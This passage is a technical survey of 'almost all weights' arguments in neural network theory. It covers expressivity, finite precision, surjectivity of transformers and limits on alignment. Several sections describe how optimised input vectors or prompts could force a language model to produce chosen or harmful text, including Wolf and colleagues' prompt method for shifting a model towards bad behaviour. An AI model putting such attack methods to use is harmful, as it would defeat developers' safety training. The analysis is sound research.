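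Let r be the smaller of the number of features per patch and the number of channels in the deep network's first hidden layer. For almost all weights of the deep network, the tensor has a CP-rank of at least r^(N/2), where N is the number of patches. With 64 patches, 10 features per patch and 10 channels per layer, the deep network has about 13,000 weights, but a shallow network needs at least 10^32 channels to compute the same function.

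The proof rearranges the tensor into a matrix, with odd-numbered patches indexing the rows and even-numbered patches the columns. A rank-one tensor becomes a rank-one matrix, so a shallow network with Z channels gives a matrix of rank at most Z. In the deep network, a pair of patches can give a matrix of rank r. Multiplying two such pairs multiplies their ranks, so four patches can give r², eight r⁴, and N r^(N/2). The rank falls below this only if certain determinants are all zero. These determinants are polynomials in the weights, so finding one choice of weights that makes any of them nonzero proves that they are all zero only on a set of measure zero.

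Cohen and colleagues prove the result separately for deep networks with tied weights, which form a null set among all the others.

The same theorem would be false for deep ReLU networks. For a set of weights with positive volume, every neuron in the second hidden layer outputs zero on every input, so the network's output is a constant, which any shallow network can compute. Cohen and colleagues mention later work that found depth gives convolutional ReLU networks a smaller advantage than it gives arithmetic circuits.

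### How well a small shallow network can do

The theorem also rules out arbitrarily close approximation. Matrices of rank at most Z form a closed set, so a matrix of higher rank lies at a positive distance from that set. But the theorem doesn't give this distance, which can be small.

Suppose 64 patches form 32 pairs, each pair contributes a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1, and the network multiplies the 32 contributions. The product has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, rank-one terms, and a shallow network needs one channel per term to match the function exactly. But most of the terms have tiny coefficients because they contain many factors of 0.1. The 529 largest terms account for 99.6% of the total squared size of the coefficients, so 529 channels may be enough in practice. If both singular values were 1, no shallow network with 529 channels could account for more than about 0.00001%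 of that total.

The theorem applies equally to both networks, so we can't use it to tell which one a trained network resembles. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites Ba and Caruana's observation that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones, which is some evidence that trained networks don't need all their depth.

### Linear regions in typical networks

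A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and the regions of input space where these pieces apply are called linear regions. Their number is a common measure of expressivity. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) has one peak between x = 0 and x = 1, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Feeding its output into another copy of the same layer gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks.

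Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a version of this construction by Telgarsky that makes 2^n teeth with 3n + 4 neurons, so 94 neurons are enough for about a billion teeth. They also show that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of the pieces.

Small enough changes to the weights leave all the pieces in place, so the set of weights that produce a billion teeth has positive volume, as does the set that produce only a few pieces. A theorem about almost all weights therefore can't rule out either case. Hanin and Rolnick instead prove that the average number of regions along a line segment in a randomly initialized network is proportional to its number of neurons, however those neurons are arranged in layers.

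A neuron adds a bend only where its input crosses the threshold set by its bias. If that threshold is drawn uniformly from an interval of length δ, the expected number of crossings is at most the total rise and fall of the input divided by δ. With ordinary initial weights, the slopes are moderate, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of bends. The sawtooth has so many bends because its slopes double at every layer.

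This argument requires more than Premise 2's condition that the weights and biases have a density. The biases must also not be too concentrated, and the slopes must stay bounded. Nothing guarantees either condition during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while networks learned to recognize MNIST digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value throughout.

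For a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, this means about 96 regions along a line. That architecture can produce at most 33³, or 35,937, because each layer can cut a piece into at most 33. In a plane, the expected number is about 96²/2, or 4,608. Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase this number by training such networks to memorize random labels for points in the plane. The number of regions rose by no more than a small factor, and the networks failed to learn the hardest tasks.

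The word "few" in their title applies only to inputs with few dimensions. The general estimate is the number of neurons raised to the input dimension d, divided by d!. With 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons, this is about 10^1,200. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, their bound is 2 raised to the number of neurons, which is no lower than the limit for every network.

It is also unclear how much the missing regions matter. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that a network with d layers always has 2^d regions. They trained it under this restriction and then let all the weights vary. On four smooth functions of one variable, the best of 30 such networks had an error 25 to 890 times lower than the best of 30 ordinary networks of the same size. When they replaced the last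 layers of an image classifier with layers restricted in the same way and retrained them on ImageNet, the classifier learned faster at first but ended with about the same accuracy.

So some weights use depth far better than typical weights do, and typical weights do worse on some tasks as a result. Gradient descent has trouble finding the better weights because small changes to the weights usually leave the number of regions unchanged, so the loss gives no direct signal to create more.

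### Rounding errors and exponentially many pieces

Many theorems about how efficiently deep ReLU networks approximate smooth functions rely on a network for x². If T is the one-tooth function above, then

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …

for x between 0 and 1. With L layers of four neurons, a network can compute x² to within 4^−L, using 2^(L−1) linear pieces. Its slopes stay moderate because the sawtooths shrink faster than their number of teeth grows. But the biases then have to be extremely precise. In layer 13, the sawtooth is only about 6 × 10^−8 high, so a bias that is off by more than this misses all of its teeth.

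Karner, Kazeev and Petersen (2023), in *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation*, argue that rounding makes such precision unlikely. They treat the rounding error in each gradient as a random relative error. If a step should change a bias by 0.001 and the relative error is about 10^−4, rounding spreads the new bias over a range of about 10^−7, which is greater than the height of the sawtooth in layer 13. By the same argument about crossings, the neuron probably adds few bends.

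From this they prove that at each training step, with probability at least one half, the number of pieces along a line is at most polynomial in the number of neurons and steps. They assume the slopes stay bounded and the nonzero bias updates are not too small on average. Under these assumptions, exponentially many pieces are unlikely but still possible. For example, a network that starts with a perfect fit receives no updates and keeps all its pieces.

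Their experiments suggest that rounding is rarely the main obstacle. With 32-bit numbers, the relative error of a gradient could be up to five orders of magnitude larger than the relative error of a single rounding, so the assumed noise is realistic. But when they trained ordinary networks to approximate a parabola and a cosine, the number of regions stayed far below the bound, and the amount of noise had no clear effect.

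Noise did destroy regions when training started from the 12- or 14-layer network for x² and aimed for 0.99999x², and more noise destroyed more of them. But the mean squared error barely changed, so the lost regions had contributed little to the accuracy.

### Constructions that need unlimited digits

Some famous expressivity results for recurrent networks, which update a hidden state using the same weights at every time step, no longer hold with finite precision. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard idealized computer with unlimited memory. About 1,000 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

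Such a network can have unlimited memory because a single number can store a whole stack of bits. The network stores each bit as the digit 1 or 3 in base 4. To add a bit, it divides the number by 4 and puts the new digit right after the point. To remove that bit, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit. Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the reading head. The weights need only a few digits, but the state needs another digit for every stored bit. A 32-bit number can hold about 12 of these digits, and a 64-bit number about 26.

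Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved in *Analog computation via neural networks* that, with real weights, the networks can do more than any Turing machine in polynomial time, and that their power is unbounded given exponential time. The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of the weights, which could, for example, list which computer programs eventually stop. Almost all real numbers have digits that no program can generate, because there are only countably many programs. But every number a computer stores is in the null set of exceptions.

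*The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that the 1992 result assumes infinite precision and unlimited extra time steps, which real networks generally don't have. A recurrent network with a fixed size and finite precision has only finitely many states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision can recognize exactly the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Such a network can check whether a string has an even number of ones, but it can't check whether the brackets match in strings of every length.

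This limit is less severe than it sounds, since it also applies to a laptop, which has finite memory too. A thousand 32-bit numbers allow 2^32,000 states. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) studies how much a network can do in practice, which depends on how it uses those states. A ReLU neuron that adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing one can count exactly up to about 16.8 million with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, it gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

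Unlimited digits can also let a network of fixed size reach unlimited accuracy. The neuron sin(wx) has only one weight, yet for almost all lists of n inputs, some value of w brings the n outputs arbitrarily close to any n targets between −1 and 1. The exceptions are lists of inputs that satisfy an equation with whole-number coefficients, such as 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. Any two rational numbers satisfy such an equation, so the statement is false for every list of two or more inputs that a computer can store. For example, with inputs 1 and 2, the outputs can't both be close to 1, because sin(2w) is close to 0 whenever sin(w) is close to 1.

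If the inputs have many digits, the outputs can still come close to most targets, but suitable weights are extremely rare. With ten inputs and a permitted error of 0.01, fewer than one in 10^20 values of w typically work. A 32-bit weight has at most 2^32 settings, so this neuron can't produce all 2^33 yes-or-no labellings of 33 inputs. Similarly, a network with W such weights can't produce every labelling of more than 32W inputs.

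### Expressivity with machine numbers

The classical theorems on approximation assume exact arithmetic, so it is not obvious that they hold for networks that run on computers.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, proved versions of the memorization and universal approximation theorems for floating-point arithmetic. In common floating-point formats, ReLU networks can memorize any n input-output pairs, under a mild condition on the inputs, with a number of parameters proportional to n. They can also approximate any continuous function on a unit cube to any accuracy, apart from the unavoidable error of rounding the output. Finite precision therefore makes little difference if we ask only whether suitable weights exist.

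Park, Park and Hwang (2026) extend this to gradients in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*. They prove that a seven-layer network can produce any chosen output and any chosen gradient at every input in a large range. The gradient is taken with respect to the input and computed by automatic differentiation. The theorem covers common activation functions, including ReLU, GELU and tanh, and formats such as bfloat16 and 32-bit floats.

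When arithmetic is rounded, a network's computed gradients don't have to match the function it computes. One part of the network produces the outputs and multiplies its gradients by small weights until they round to zero. Another part always outputs zero but produces the chosen gradients. A network could therefore perform a task perfectly while its computed gradient is zero everywhere. With exact arithmetic, this would be impossible unless the output were constant. Park and colleagues suggest using such gradients to protect a network against attacks that rely on gradients.

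In this title, "almost all" describes the functions the theorem covers. It doesn't refer to a share of the weights or involve null sets. For ReLU, these are all functions whose inputs are at most an eighth of the largest number in the format. In the 32-bit format, that range includes about 98.8% of all numbers and excludes only those above roughly 4 × 10^37, which hardly any application needs.

The construction is essentially a lookup table, because it contains a separate group of neurons for each possible input. A network with a single 32-bit input needs about four billion groups, and a network that takes 784-pixel images, with each pixel stored as a 32-bit number, needs more than 10^7,500.

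No other construction could avoid this for all functions. A network with W 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32W) settings, while there are 2^(32n) ways to assign a 32-bit output to each of n inputs. If W is smaller than n, the network can therefore compute at most one in 2^(32(n−W)) of these functions. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, so even a network with a trillion weights can compute almost none of the functions of two such numbers. Both statements about "almost all" functions are correct, but the positive one allows networks of any size.

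### How many directions in weight space matter

Functional dimension measures a network's expressivity near one particular setting of its weights. It is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, calculate it from the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights on a finite batch of inputs. The rank of this matrix is the functional dimension for that batch, and the full functional dimension is the largest rank that any batch gives.

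One of their examples is a network with seven parameters,

a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c,

at the setting where it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). The inputs −1, ½ and 3/2 give a matrix of rank three. Adding another input between the two bends and one more to the right of both raises the rank to five. Five is the most that the rescaling symmetry allows.

Grigsby and colleagues found that the functional dimension depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute. For example, the same network can compute ReLU(x) in several ways. If the first neuron produces the whole output and the second bends at 1 but has an outgoing weight of zero, the dimension is four, because changing that outgoing weight adds a bend at 1. If both neurons bend at 0 and each produces half of the output, the dimension is three.

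In deeper ReLU networks, the functional dimension also varies between regions of positive volume. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, for almost all weights of a ReLU network with one output, the functional dimension is at most the persistent pseudodimension, a local version of a standard measure of how many points a model can fit in every possible way. They conjecture that the two are equal.

They also prove that for any fixed batch, near almost every setting of the weights, some directions in weight space change the outputs on the batch and the rest leave them all unchanged. The number of directions that change the outputs is the functional dimension for that batch. The gradient of the loss has no component along the others. For a network with a million weights, one output and 1,000 training examples, at least 999,000 directions have no effect on the outputs for the training data.

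The dimension for a batch can therefore be much more relevant to training than the full functional dimension. Suppose the two neurons in the example have almost merged, with bends at 0 and 0.000001. The full functional dimension is still five, as it is for almost all weights of this network. But the dimension for a batch is five only if the batch contains at least two inputs between the bends, and any data set with no inputs there gives a dimension of at most three.

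## Whether every output has an input that produces it

Expressivity is about what a network could compute with other weights, but we can also ask which outputs it can produce with the weights it has. A network is surjective if every output has an input that produces it. If language models were surjective from prompts to texts, then for any harmful text, some prompt would make the model write it, however carefully developers had trained the model. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many common building blocks are surjective, and conclude that safety training can't rule out any output even in theory. But the theorems are about vectors, and the step from vectors to prompts and texts is the weak part of the argument.

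### A proof that holds for all weights

Most current transformers apply each layer f in the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is layer normalisation and the added x is the residual connection. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective whenever f is continuous.

The proof is short when x is a single number. LN(x) stays within a bounded range, so the absolute value of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. For any target y, g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) is therefore at most y when x = y − M and at least y when x = y + M. Since g is continuous, it equals y at some x in that range.

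For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself. Let F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M, so F maps a ball of that radius into itself. Therefore some x satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), so g(x) = y.

The exceptional set is empty, so the result does not depend on genericity or any assumption about training. It covers attention layers, whole sequences of vectors, and any other normalisation that is continuous and bounded. A composition of surjective maps is surjective, so a stack of such layers is too.

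Continuity depends on the small constant that engineers add inside layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab leave it out for simplicity. This changes the proofs, although they write that it doesn't. Without the constant, normalisation turns any two unequal numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two coordinates of x + LN(x) therefore always differ by more than 2, and no input gives (0.5, 0). With the constant, inputs whose coordinates are almost equal produce the missing outputs. Real networks include the constant, so the theorem applies to them.

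The proof also shows that the required input lies within M of the target. The layer therefore hardly differs from the identity map far from the origin. Jiang and Haghtalab themselves give the identity map as an example of a surjective function that does nothing interesting. An untrained transformer with random weights is surjective as well, so we can't use surjectivity to determine whether a model is dangerous.

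### Layers without a residual connection

Genericity matters for linear attention, a variant of attention that leaves out the softmax to reduce computation. Suppose each position holds a single number. The first output is ca₁³, where c is a product of three weights, and the second is c(a₁²a₂ + a₂³). Both can take any value unless c = 0. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab show that for almost all weights the outputs grow without limit as the inputs do, and that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Every continuous map with these two properties is surjective. Their result excludes a null set of weights and a null set of outputs.

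A tiny c is allowed, but ordinary outputs then require large inputs. If c = 10^−12, an output of 1 requires an input of 10,000. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that training tends to produce matrices with some very small singular values, and that some outputs may then need very large or unusual inputs.

Ordinary softmax attention fails to be surjective for more than a measure-zero set of weights. In an example that again has one number per position, the weights make a position attend less to itself as its own number grows. If the first output is 0, the second cannot exceed about 0.28 in absolute value, whatever the second input is. A similar bound holds for all nearby weights and outputs, so the weights for which attention is not surjective have positive volume.

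Plain multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weight matrices and activation functions, can also fail to be surjective. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer has only positive weights into some output coordinate, that coordinate can't fall below its bias. With 1,000 hidden neurons and random weights symmetric about zero, the chance of this for a given coordinate is only about 10^−301. Other failures are much more common. A network with one input and one output is surjective only if its output goes to plus infinity as the input grows in one direction and to minus infinity as it grows in the other. With symmetric random weights, the chance of this is 25% for two hidden neurons and approaches 50% as the width grows, so even very wide networks fail at least half the time. The theorem shows only that the failures have positive volume, which would be true whether the chance of failure was 10^−301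 or 50%.

### From vectors to prompts

In the theorem for transformers, the attacker can choose any real vector for each position. A user can only send tokens from a finite list, and the model has one fixed vector for each token. There are only countably many token prompts, so the final states they produce form a null set. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results assume direct control over the input vectors and don't directly cover attacks that use prompts.

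Text generation also differs from the theorem's setting because the model's earlier outputs become part of its input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if a transformer received its own output vector as its next input, the map from the prompt to the first two outputs would never be surjective. Each output stays within a fixed distance of the input at its position, so the second output would stay within that distance of the first. They call this limitation arguably reassuring, but it doesn't rule out any text. Real models feed back the chosen token's vector, and they can write a text as long as the right token has the highest score at each step.

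In their demonstration, they searched for input vectors that make GPT-2's last layer produce a given sentence. The 45 targets were 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. The search succeeded for all of them and took about ten seconds per token. They conclude that a model's output alone is weak evidence that a text was in its training data, especially when the input is unusual. This conclusion is reasonable for inputs like these, since the search put the sentence into the vectors. Each vector has ample room for this, because it has at least 768 coordinates and the token it has to produce carries only about 16 bits.

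Someone who can insert arbitrary vectors into a model usually has its weights and could change them instead. Users who can upload images have somewhat more freedom than users who can only type, although pixel values are bounded and the image still has to pass through an encoder.

Jiang and Haghtalab apply the theorem to two other kinds of model. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. If each step is deterministic and adds a bounded correction, the fixed-point proof applies, so every image has some starting noise that produces it. But in normal use a computer draws the noise from a Gaussian, and the required noise may be extremely improbable. The other is a transformer that controls a robot. Each action depends on a new observation, so the problem with feeding back outputs doesn't arise, and almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that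 produces it. But these observations are again arbitrary vectors, which a real camera may be unable to produce.

The robot case is still more worrying, because the attacker may know exactly which movement would do damage. An attacker who has to specify an entire text output already has that text. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that forcing only the beginning of an answer may be enough, because the model might then continue with information the attacker lacks. Whether the model would do so depends on what it has learned, which can't be inferred from surjectivity.

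### Counting the texts that a prompt can reach

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also let the prompt consist of freely chosen vectors, but with limited size and precision. Suppose there are m vectors with d coordinates each, every coordinate lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values that round to the same multiple of ε. The number of distinguishable prompts is then at most

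(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm).

Greedy decoding turns each prompt into one text, so there can't be more reachable texts than prompts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of n tokens. Some of them must be unreachable once n exceeds

m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V,

and from there on, each additional token divides the largest possible share of reachable texts by V.

For the language model Pythia-1B, d is 2,048, V is 50,304, r is about 66 and ε is about 0.001. This gives a limit of 2,234 tokens per prompt vector. A single vector can produce fewer than one in 10^46 of the texts that are ten tokens longer than this limit. The counting argument for hidden states gives a similar limit of 2,098 tokens if each coordinate has 16 bits.

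Counting ordinary prompts requires no rounding. There are V^m prompts of m tokens, so they can produce at most one in V of the texts that are m + 1 tokens long.

A bound that makes nearly all texts unreachable can still allow the ordinary ones, because nearly all texts are random strings of tokens. The bound for Pythia-1B allows about 10^10,500 different texts from one vector. If ordinary text carries 3 bits per token, that is enough for every ordinary text of up to about 11,600 tokens. The bound therefore doesn't show that any particular harmful text is unreachable.

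Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction with a procedure called cramming. They froze a model, optimised one to five prompt vectors to make it write a given text, and checked whether it reproduced the text exactly. They used 20 texts for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. In their slides, they report a slope of about 137 tokens per vector for Pythia-1B.

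The abstract describes the theoretical bound as tight up to a factor of less than 10, but the table in the paper and slides doesn't support this for all models. It gives the following ratios of the bound to the measured slope for book text:

| Model | Basic bound | Refined bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 14.1 | 7.9 |
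| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 11.5 | 8.8 |

The refined bound accounts for hidden states filling only part of the available space and for some tokens being easier to produce than others. It also assumes that the region sizes for successive tokens are independent, so it is an estimate rather than a proved limit. The figures for Pythia-1B are also somewhat inconsistent. The basic bound of 2,234 is about 16 times the slope of 137, but a ratio of 7.8 would imply a slope of about 288. The lower slope may come from random tokens, which were harder to produce than book text.

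Some of the gap between the bound and the experiments may arise because the optimisation can fail to find a suitable vector even when one exists. The measured slopes are therefore lower limits on what these models can produce.

Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit for prompts of any length by assuming that a transformer can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. They connect this limit with an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. But for Pythia-1B, the limit takes effect only for texts of more than 10^10,000 tokens, so it can't explain why copying fails at lengths that fit into a model's context window.

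### Why the two results are compatible

Jiang and Haghtalab consider lists of vectors that the network computes in one pass, whereas Meyer and colleagues count texts that the model writes token by token. The surjectivity theorem allows one free input vector for every output position, while the counting bound matters when a few input vectors have to produce a long text. The GPT-2 demonstration used as many vectors as tokens, and for a model of that size the bound would allow hundreds of tokens per vector.

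The third difference is that real networks round their numbers. Rounding limits the information in each coordinate and can make even a very simple layer non-surjective. Adding 1 is surjective on the real numbers, but in bfloat16 no stored input gives exactly 0.001, because neighbouring numbers just above −1 are about 0.004 apart. More generally, a map from a finite set to itself is surjective only if it is injective, so if a layer of this kind gives the same output for two stored inputs, it misses some other stored output.

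### Positive probability

There is a simpler argument that a language model can produce any text. When a model samples its next token, a softmax turns each token's score into a probability using exponentials, which are never zero. Every token therefore has a positive probability at every step, so every text does too.

In exact arithmetic, every output has an input that can produce it, but this is little help in predicting what happens in practice. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.001, the whole text has a probability of 10^−300. With 32-bit numbers, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest one gets a probability of exactly zero. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling.

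Jiang and Haghtalab point out that greedy decoding may be unable to produce a text that has positive probability. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors −1, 0.5 and 1, and a token's score is its vector multiplied by the hidden state. The middle token's probability can reach 36%, but it never scores higher than both of the others. If a token's vector is suitably separated from the others, surjectivity implies that some final state makes it the greedy choice. They add that its probability approaches one as that state gets longer. However, GPT-2 and most later models limit the length of the last state by normalising it once more before they compute the scores.

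Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove something stronger than positive probability: under certain conditions, a prompt can make a rare behaviour common. Their theorem doesn't rest on the softmax. They write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the initial weight of the bad component. A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋, by Bayes' rule. If each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds by e^β on average, a prompt of

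(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the model's behaviour score to within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two.

The conditions are demanding, because P₋ has to keep behaving badly after every prompt and stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text gets. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence with a probability of one in a billion each time. Every text of bad sentences would then have a positive probability, but no prompt would make one more likely. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this model because the probability of n bad sentences in a row falls to zero as n grows and no persistently bad component has a fixed positive weight.

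Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated P₋ with a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to show an unwanted behaviour. When they prompted the original model with text from this copy, its behaviour shifted after roughly three sentences, about as the theory predicted. Their proof gives a way to look for the prompt, which a bare existence theorem does not, and the method worked here even though the copy was an imperfect substitute for P₋.

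### Rare inputs and people who search

How much a small probability protects a system depends on how people choose its inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, they used optimisation to find a nearby adversarial example, which is an image changed very slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies it. For one network trained on MNIST digits, changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

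*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability but are dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule. The comparison also can't be literally right for a continuous network. If the correct class scores strictly highest on some image, it also scores highest on all images close enough to it, so the adversarial examples aren't dense. If a wrong class scores strictly highest, it also does so in a small region around that image, so the misclassified images have positive volume, unlike the rationals.

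Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a better explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributing the problem mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal absolute value. If we change every pixel by the same small amount and match the signs of the changes to the signs of the weights, the 784 effects add up. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about 28 times a single effect. The chance that random signs achieve even half of the full effect is below 10^−44, but anyone who knows the weights can read off the right signs.

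A theorem that bounds the probability of failure under random inputs can therefore be correct and still offer no protection against someone who searches for a failure. But an input can exist and still be infeasible to find. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any file into a string of, say, 256 bits. For a typical string, some file almost certainly produces it, but the best general method known for finding one is to try files one after another, which would take about 10^77 attempts. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding the required input may be intractable in the worst case, but they argue that an attacker only needs to succeed in some cases, and that the many successful attacks on language models suggest that computation is rarely the obstacle. Those attacks are much better evidence of vulnerability than the surjectivity theorem, because in each one somebody found an input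 that worked.

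## Alignment arguments that appeal to almost all weights, goals or models

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many arguments about alignment start from the claim that most networks, goals or models of some kind have a property, and conclude that the one training produces will probably have it too. This inference needs something like Premise 2, because training has to select from the set in roughly the way that "most" is measured. In some of these arguments "most" is measured by volume, in others by comparing infinite sets or counting permutations, and in some it has no precise meaning.

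### Rules that training almost never satisfies exactly

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (preprint, July 2026) argues that training can't teach a network to obey a rule exactly on every input, including inputs it never saw in training, unless the architecture enforces the rule. The argument covers rules that are equations the output must satisfy at each input, such as "the output probabilities add up to 1", which a softmax enforces for all weights.

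The main theorem assumes that the activation functions are analytic, that the network has enough weights to fit one more example than the training set contains, and that the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly is connected. It concludes that the weights in this set that also obey the rule everywhere have zero volume. Volume is measured along the set itself, which has fewer dimensions than the weight space.

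The proof uses the lemma on analytic functions twice. It first adds a new input to the training set, paired with an output that breaks the rule. Some weights fit the enlarged set, so they fit the original data and break the rule at the new input. The amount by which the network breaks the rule at that input is an analytic function on the fitting set. This function is nonzero at those weights, so it is zero only on a null set. For any fixed weights, the violation is also an analytic function of the input, so a network that breaks the rule at one input breaks it at almost all inputs.

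Suppose a network has two outputs, c₁ + v₁tanh(x) and c₂ + v₂tanh(x), which should always add up to 1. Its one training example has input 0 and targets 0.3 and 0.7. Since tanh(0) = 0, the network fits the example when c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.7, for any v₁ and v₂. The weights that fit form a plane, but the outputs add up to 1 at other inputs only on the line v₁ = −v₂ in that plane.

The preprint states the theorem for networks with a single output, where it is much less interesting because only constant networks can satisfy the rule. The solutions of a nontrivial analytic equation in one variable are isolated points, and a continuous output can't jump between them. With several outputs, the theorem covers realistic rules, such as one about the sum of probabilities. The theorem also requires the fitting set to be connected, which is a real restriction. The preprint cites data sets for which the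 fitting set has several separate pieces, and a witness in one piece proves nothing about the others.

The argument is weakest where it applies the theorem to training. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar showed that gradient descent from random initial weights has probability zero of being in any given null set after any finite number of steps. The preprint extends this result to the limit of training, calling the extension standard in proofs that gradient descent avoids saddle points. But the whole fitting set is also null in the weight space. If the extension were valid for every null set, training would have probability zero of converging to a perfect fit, which contradicts the preprint's assumption that it does converge to one.

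The proofs about saddle points work because a strict saddle repels almost all nearby weights. The weights that satisfy the rule belong to the set that training converges to, so they don't repel nearby weights. In the example, plain gradient descent never changes v₁ and v₂, so their sum keeps its random initial value and the network violates the rule, as the preprint predicts. With weight decay on v₁ and v₂, both shrink towards zero. The network still violates the rule with probability one after any finite number of steps, but it satisfies the rule exactly in the limit. The argument from finitely many steps applies equally to both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the rule holds in the limit.

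A better proof would show that the points training converges to are spread out along the fitting set. This is plausible for plain gradient descent with small steps, which moves almost at right angles to a smooth fitting set once it gets close. But it would need a separate argument, and that argument would fail for training methods that favour particular solutions.

The preprint acknowledges that it does not settle whether networks can approximately obey a rule, since the weights that nearly obey it may have positive volume. They do in the example, where the outputs add up to 1 + (v₁ + v₂)tanh(x), which differs from 1 by at most |v₁ + v₂|. If v₁ and v₂ start as Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01, the outputs' sum stays within 0.03 of 1 at every input with probability about 97%. Rounding on a computer can also make the sum of softmax outputs differ slightly from 1.

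This concession matters more for safety than the theorem does, because most safety rules have a tolerance. Many are inequalities, such as "the arm never moves faster than one metre per second". No useful analytic equation can express such a rule, because an analytic function that is zero at every permitted speed is zero at every speed. A network that stays well below the limit on a bounded set of inputs will stay below it after small changes to its weights, so the weights that obey the rule can have positive volume. The theorem also doesn't cover non-negative outputs, which are another inequality, although the preprint lists them among the properties that only architecture can guarantee. One would need to know the margin, as in Premise 3, to tell whether training produces a network that is safe within a tolerance.

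### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interpretability researchers would like to show that a model follows a particular algorithm, such as one they know to be safe. A popular method, causal abstraction, tests this by intervening on the network. If changing part of the hidden state always has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm, the researchers conclude that this part plays the role of that variable.

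The sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm can complete such sentences by storing in one variable whether the giver was introduced first or second, then naming the other person. To test whether a model implements this algorithm, researchers run it on two sentences, one where the giver was introduced first and one where the giver was introduced second, and copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other. If this part holds the variable, the model should now name the giver instead of the recipient. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model does what the algorithm predicts.

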